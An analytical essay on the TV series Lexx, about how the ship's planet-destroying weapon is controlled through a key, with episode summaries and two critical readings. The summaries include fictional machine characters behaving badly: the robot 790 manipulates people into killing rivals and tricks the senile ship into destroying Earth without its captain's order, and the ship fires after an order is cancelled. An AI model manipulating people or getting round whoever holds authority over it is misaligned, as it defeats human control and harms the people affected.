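In "Terminal", Zev holds the key while Stanley lies frozen with an injured heart, and she has 790 look for a hospital. 790 finds MedSat, a space station whose receptionist turns Stanley away because he has no insurance. Zev orders the Lexx to destroy the planet that the station orbits, and the hospital immediately gives Stanley its top doctor, according to Green. The York viewer's *Lexx* list describes the planet as small, and neither guide mentions any inhabitants.

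Destroying the planet got Stanley his operation, but it also showed the doctors that the ship was worth stealing. The doctor saves Stanley's life, then takes Zev to dinner and asks her for the key. When she refuses, he knocks her out, and he and his colleagues torture her for it. She kills them as a Cluster Lizard and rescues Kai, but a blast of plasma meant for him hits her. She returns the key to Stanley just before she dissolves.

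The same thing happens for a sillier reason two episodes later, in "Luvliner". Stanley and Xev want to visit a brothel in space but have no money, so Stanley blows up a moon to persuade the receptionist to let them in free. The receptionist calls bounty hunters to take the ship. They throw Kai towards the sun and threaten to kill Xev unless Stanley gives up the key, but she fights them off until the heat wakes Kai and he comes back.

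Others can also use the ship without taking the key. In "White Trash", the father of the stowaway family bullies Stanley into flying to the family's home planet. After Kai rescues Xev from hostile clans there, Stanley destroys the planet.

Some of the destruction is accidental. In "Lyekka", the Lexx fires by mistake in front of the visiting astronauts. According to Green, the shot destroys their space capsule, while an old Wikipedia article says that it hit a moon. It may have hit both. In "Patches in the Sky", Stanley, who is having nightmares, threatens to destroy a mining planet run by robots unless their leader tells him something to make him feel better. The leader tells him about a place where customers can live out their dreams. Stanley cancels the order to fire, but the Lexx does not know what "cancel" means and fires anyway. When Stanley gets to the dream machine, the dead robot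 leader chases him through his dream.

### Mantrid's drones

The worst destruction in the second season comes from Mantrid and has little to do with the Lexx's weapon. Mantrid was the Divine Order's chief biological engineer, and His Divine Shadow imprisoned him because his knowledge and ambition made him dangerous. In the season's first episode, the remnant of His Divine Shadow hiding in Kai brings the crew to Mantrid, who can revive an insect larva left over from the Giga Shadow. His Divine Shadow wants the larva as a new body, and Mantrid wants its mind-transfer organ so that he can move into a machine he has built. According to Fandom's *Mantrid*, the still-possessed Kai smashes the jar containing Mantrid's organs and completes His Divine Shadow's transfer. Mantrid's devoted assistant then uses the larva's organ to move his dying master into the machine.

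Once His Divine Shadow has left him, Kai realises what he has done. Zev tells Stanley to destroy the planet immediately, with her and Kai still on it, but Stanley rescues them first. The York viewer writes that the delay gives His Divine Shadow, Mantrid and the machine time to fuse into one being. The Lexx then destroys the planet, but the machine escapes. Saving his friends may be the most decent thing Stanley does as captain, but it leads to the destruction of a universe.

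Mantrid's drones are flying mechanical arms that turn whatever they reach into more arms. McMullen, in *'Lexx' appeal*, sees them as a reference to the period's panic about nanotechnology. They follow the crew for most of the season, destroying the hospital, the astronauts' home planet, a space station where Stanley has just stood trial, and Woz. By "Patches in the Sky", whole galaxies are disappearing and the universe has less than a year left. Two episodes later, it has about thirty days. Mantrid says he means to destroy humanity and will leave the crew until last, as a "reward" for creating him.

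790 helps the crew twice. In "Norb", its method for destroying the drones aboard is to reverse the ship's drive. Its other contribution depends on a failed plan by Brizon, Mantrid's former teacher, who claims he left a trapdoor in Mantrid's machine that he can trigger through a captured drone. The crew catch one and the drones stop, but Mantrid is only pretending to be beaten. He destroys Brizon, and the crew are left with one deactivated arm.

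In the season's last episode, "The End of the Universe", more than half of the Light Zone has become drones. Stanley attaches the captured arm to 790, which can then make its own drones and convert many of Mantrid's. According to the York viewer's list, they all "fight for Xev", apparently because 790 has passed on its devotion to her.

It comes too late to win the war. Lyekka, the plant creature who recreated Xev, finds Mantrid and badly damages him, but he kills her and recovers. The crew then trick him into sending all his drones after the Lexx. So much mass in one place makes the universe collapse, which destroys Mantrid and throws the Lexx into the Dark Zone. The drones' obedience had let Mantrid consume most of a universe, but it also made the trap work, because they all went where he sent them.

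### Fire and Water

The third season takes place around Fire and Water, two planets that share an atmosphere and turn out to be the afterlife. Evil people go to Fire, and good people go to Water. The Lexx is too hungry to leave, and Prince, who rules Fire, wants to use it to destroy Water.

Prince first tries to get what he wants through Stanley. Stanley has fallen for May, a woman Kai found on Water, and she dies of an arrow wound. According to Green in *Lexx Season 3*, Stanley promises to use the Lexx against Water if Prince brings her back. May comes back to life, but Xev stops Stanley from keeping his promise.

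In "The Key", Stanley decides to destroy Fire instead and let the ship eat the pieces. He gives a standing order to fire the next time the Lexx points at the planet, according to TMDB's *Season 3 (2000)*. Prince, in Xev's form, then demands that he give up command, while the real Xev is lost on the planets below. TMDB and Green both call the woman Xev to preserve the episode's surprise. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Lexx* reveals her identity and praises Xenia Seeberg for playing her with Prince's coldness.

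When the crew learn that sexual climax releases the key, Prince seduces Stanley and takes it. He cancels the order to attack Fire and aims the ship at Water. The Lexx obeys, so it can evidently understand a change of plan by this point. Kai has become suspicious and tested the impostor's kisses. He kills her before the ship fires, and the key returns to Stanley.

By the end of the season, Xev actually commands the ship. A failed rescue in "Girltown" leaves her alone with the key, according to Green. Stanley then drowns, and Prince condemns his soul to Fire. Kai goes into the planet's core to find him. While he is there, 790 persuades Xev that destroying the planets is the only way to get Kai back, according to Fandom's *Heaven and Hell* and TV Guide's *Lexx Season 3 Episodes*. 790 also wants Kai back because it loves him by this point. Xev destroys Fire, which frees Kai and allows Stanley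 to return to his frozen body.

Prince, now a spirit, gains control of the Lexx and destroys Water. Fandom does not explain how, but he probably possessed the ship itself, since it is hard to see how he could have carried the key without a body. If so, this was the first time anyone fired the weapon without having the key or going through the person who had it. The souls of both planets escape and fly to Earth, where they are reborn.

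### The key on Earth

The Lexx reaches Earth at the start of the twenty-first century. Prince now runs the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), and his follower Priest becomes president. In "Stan Down", Priest and Stanley plot to kill Prince, but the scheme destroys Orlando, Florida. Priest dresses as a Cuban general to claim responsibility, then destroys Cuba by bombing it, as Elhefnawy recounts in Strange Horizons.

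The ship still depends on the key for most of this season. In "Fluff Daddy", an actress who looks like Lyekka has sex with Stanley to get the key. In the following episode, according to TV Guide's *Lexx Season 4 Episodes*, the Lexx no longer responds to his commands. He has been its captain for more than four thousand years, nearly all of them spent frozen, but he cannot control it without the key.

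Priest needs the key too. In "Dutch Treat", he and his wife, Bunny, shoot nearly all the workers who breed the ship's shuttle insects, called moths, to get it. They order the Lexx to destroy the Earth. The ship is starving and has only enough power to destroy Ottawa, so it eats Holland instead. Xev gets Bunny to release the key by having sex with her, and Stanley intercepts it on its way to Xev.

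790 spends the season trying to get rid of anyone who might come between it and Kai. It has no hands, so it relies on persuading others to act for it. It designs a television contest on an island it knows is full of murderous alien probes, and has Stanley entered as a contestant. In "769", it agrees to help Prince kill Stanley and Xev in return for a body. In "Haley's Comet", a visiting student takes an interest in Kai, and 790 guides another student, Haley, to a weapon and talks her into killing people.

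### How 790 destroys the Earth

In the last episode, "Yo Way Yo", the Earth faces two other threats before 790 gets involved. Plant creatures resembling Lyekka, which have already stripped other planets of life, attack it with tentacled asteroids the size of moons. The scientist Ernst Longbore has built a rocket and plans to escape in it with a crew of schoolgirls. Out of spite, he leaves behind a particle accelerator that will measure the mass of the Higgs boson and, by the physics of the series, shrink the planet to the size of a pea. Priest and Bunny take his place on the rocket, and the launch burns him to death.

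Kai, Stanley and Xev tow the accelerator away from Earth to use it against the aliens. Prince finally makes Kai mortal, as he had promised to do if Kai won a game of chess. 790 then gets the Lexx, by now senile, to destroy the Earth so that nobody there can compete for Kai.

TV Tropes describes 790 as taking advantage of the ship's senility to "trick" it, and does not mention 790 obtaining the key. Stanley was almost certainly still captain. He had recovered the key in "Dutch Treat", and in the episode before the finale the Lexx fires on one of the aliens' asteroids and Stanley decides to leave Earth for good. 790 could not have taken the key from him in either of the usual ways, because Stanley neither died nor had sex with 790.

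The ship had always had a weakness that 790 could exploit. Its captain commands it by voice, and according to the old Wikipedia article, the Lexx will "usually" respond only to the key's holder. It also takes remarks literally even when they aren't addressed to it, as the astronauts found out. 790 knew the ship well because it had been linked to it since "Super Nova" to search for planets. The robot may have convinced the Lexx that the order came from Stanley, or the ship may have forgotten whom it was supposed to obey. The word "trick" fits the first explanation better. The key still made Stanley captain, but it no longer stopped others from using the weapon.

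790 kills everyone on Earth to keep Kai, but gains nothing, because Kai dies shortly afterwards. The crew attack the remaining asteroid, and Kai steers the accelerator into its core, crashing much as he did at the start of the first film. He laughs at the irony before the accelerator finishes its measurement and destroys him and the asteroid. Fuller summaries put the Earth's destruction before Kai's death, although TV Tropes jokes that the Earth is destroyed just after a hero has sacrificed himself to save it.

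The Lexx falls apart from old age, leaving behind a young ship that has been growing inside it. The new ship gives its key to Stanley, who names the ship Little Lexx and tells it to find them a home. On the way out, it sucks up 790, which is floating in space.

### Two readings of the destruction

The series can be read as showing that an obedient weapon is as dangerous as whoever commands it. This reading fits the plots about the key. The ship threatens Water first because Stanley wants a woman back and later because Prince hates the place, and it destroys a planet because Zev needs a surgeon. The reading also explains why every show of strength attracts thieves, since the ship obeys whoever takes the key.

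But the captain's character is a poor guide to how much damage the ship does. Seeberg called Xev almost the crew's moral voice, yet Xev destroys Fire as captain, and Zev before her uses a planet to settle a dispute about insurance. Stanley's one act of loyalty in "Mantrid" leads to far more deaths than his lust does. In "Patches in the Sky", the planet is destroyed after its attacker has changed his mind. The Earth is destroyed without any order from the captain. The ship is dangerous under any captain if it misunderstands him or can no longer recognise him.

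On the other reading, the planets are destroyed because the comedy needs a universe without moral order. Elhefnawy's essay makes the best case for this. He quotes Brian Downey, who played Stanley, as saying that the series mostly offers no excuse for behaviour beyond "it happens". Fans noticed this too. The "Laws of Lexx", a list that Barstow's *Lexx FAQ* (2001) took from a message board, include "There is no Prime Directive", a reference to the *Star Trek* rule against interfering with other civilisations. This reading explains the accidents, and why the crew can destroy a world and go looking for a brothel in the next episode. It also fits the ending, since Donovan told Elhefnawy that he had always planned for the Earth to meet the same fate as the other places the crew visit.

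The third season is the main difficulty for this view, because it gives the universe a literal moral order in which the dead go to one of two planets according to how they lived. When Stanley is judged, Prince condemns him for general cowardice and for trying to destroy the planet Water, but not for the 94 worlds that died because of the information he carried. Prince is hardly impartial, since he proposed the attack on Water himself. The moral order becomes one more thing the Lexx destroys when it blows up both planets in the next episode, and Stanley wakes with no memory of his trial.

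Donovan's complaint about "do-gooders" and Gigeroff's about "preachy, moralizing sci-fi" only partly support this second reading. They show that the writers did not want to lecture, but a story can follow the consequences of its characters' actions without lecturing. The writers also had serious targets. Gigeroff called the decision to put Prince in charge of the ATF "an indirect response to Waco", the deadly 1993 siege of a religious sect in Texas that began with a raid by the bureau.

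The second reading better explains the tone of the series and why almost nobody is held responsible when a planet is destroyed. It does not explain why the writers kept such close track of the key when they could have had planets destroyed without it. The first reading is more useful there, though the finale requires a change to it. Donovan had decided that the Earth would be destroyed, but the writers gave the decision to 790, a servant whose own programming had made it jealous, rather than to Stanley or Prince.
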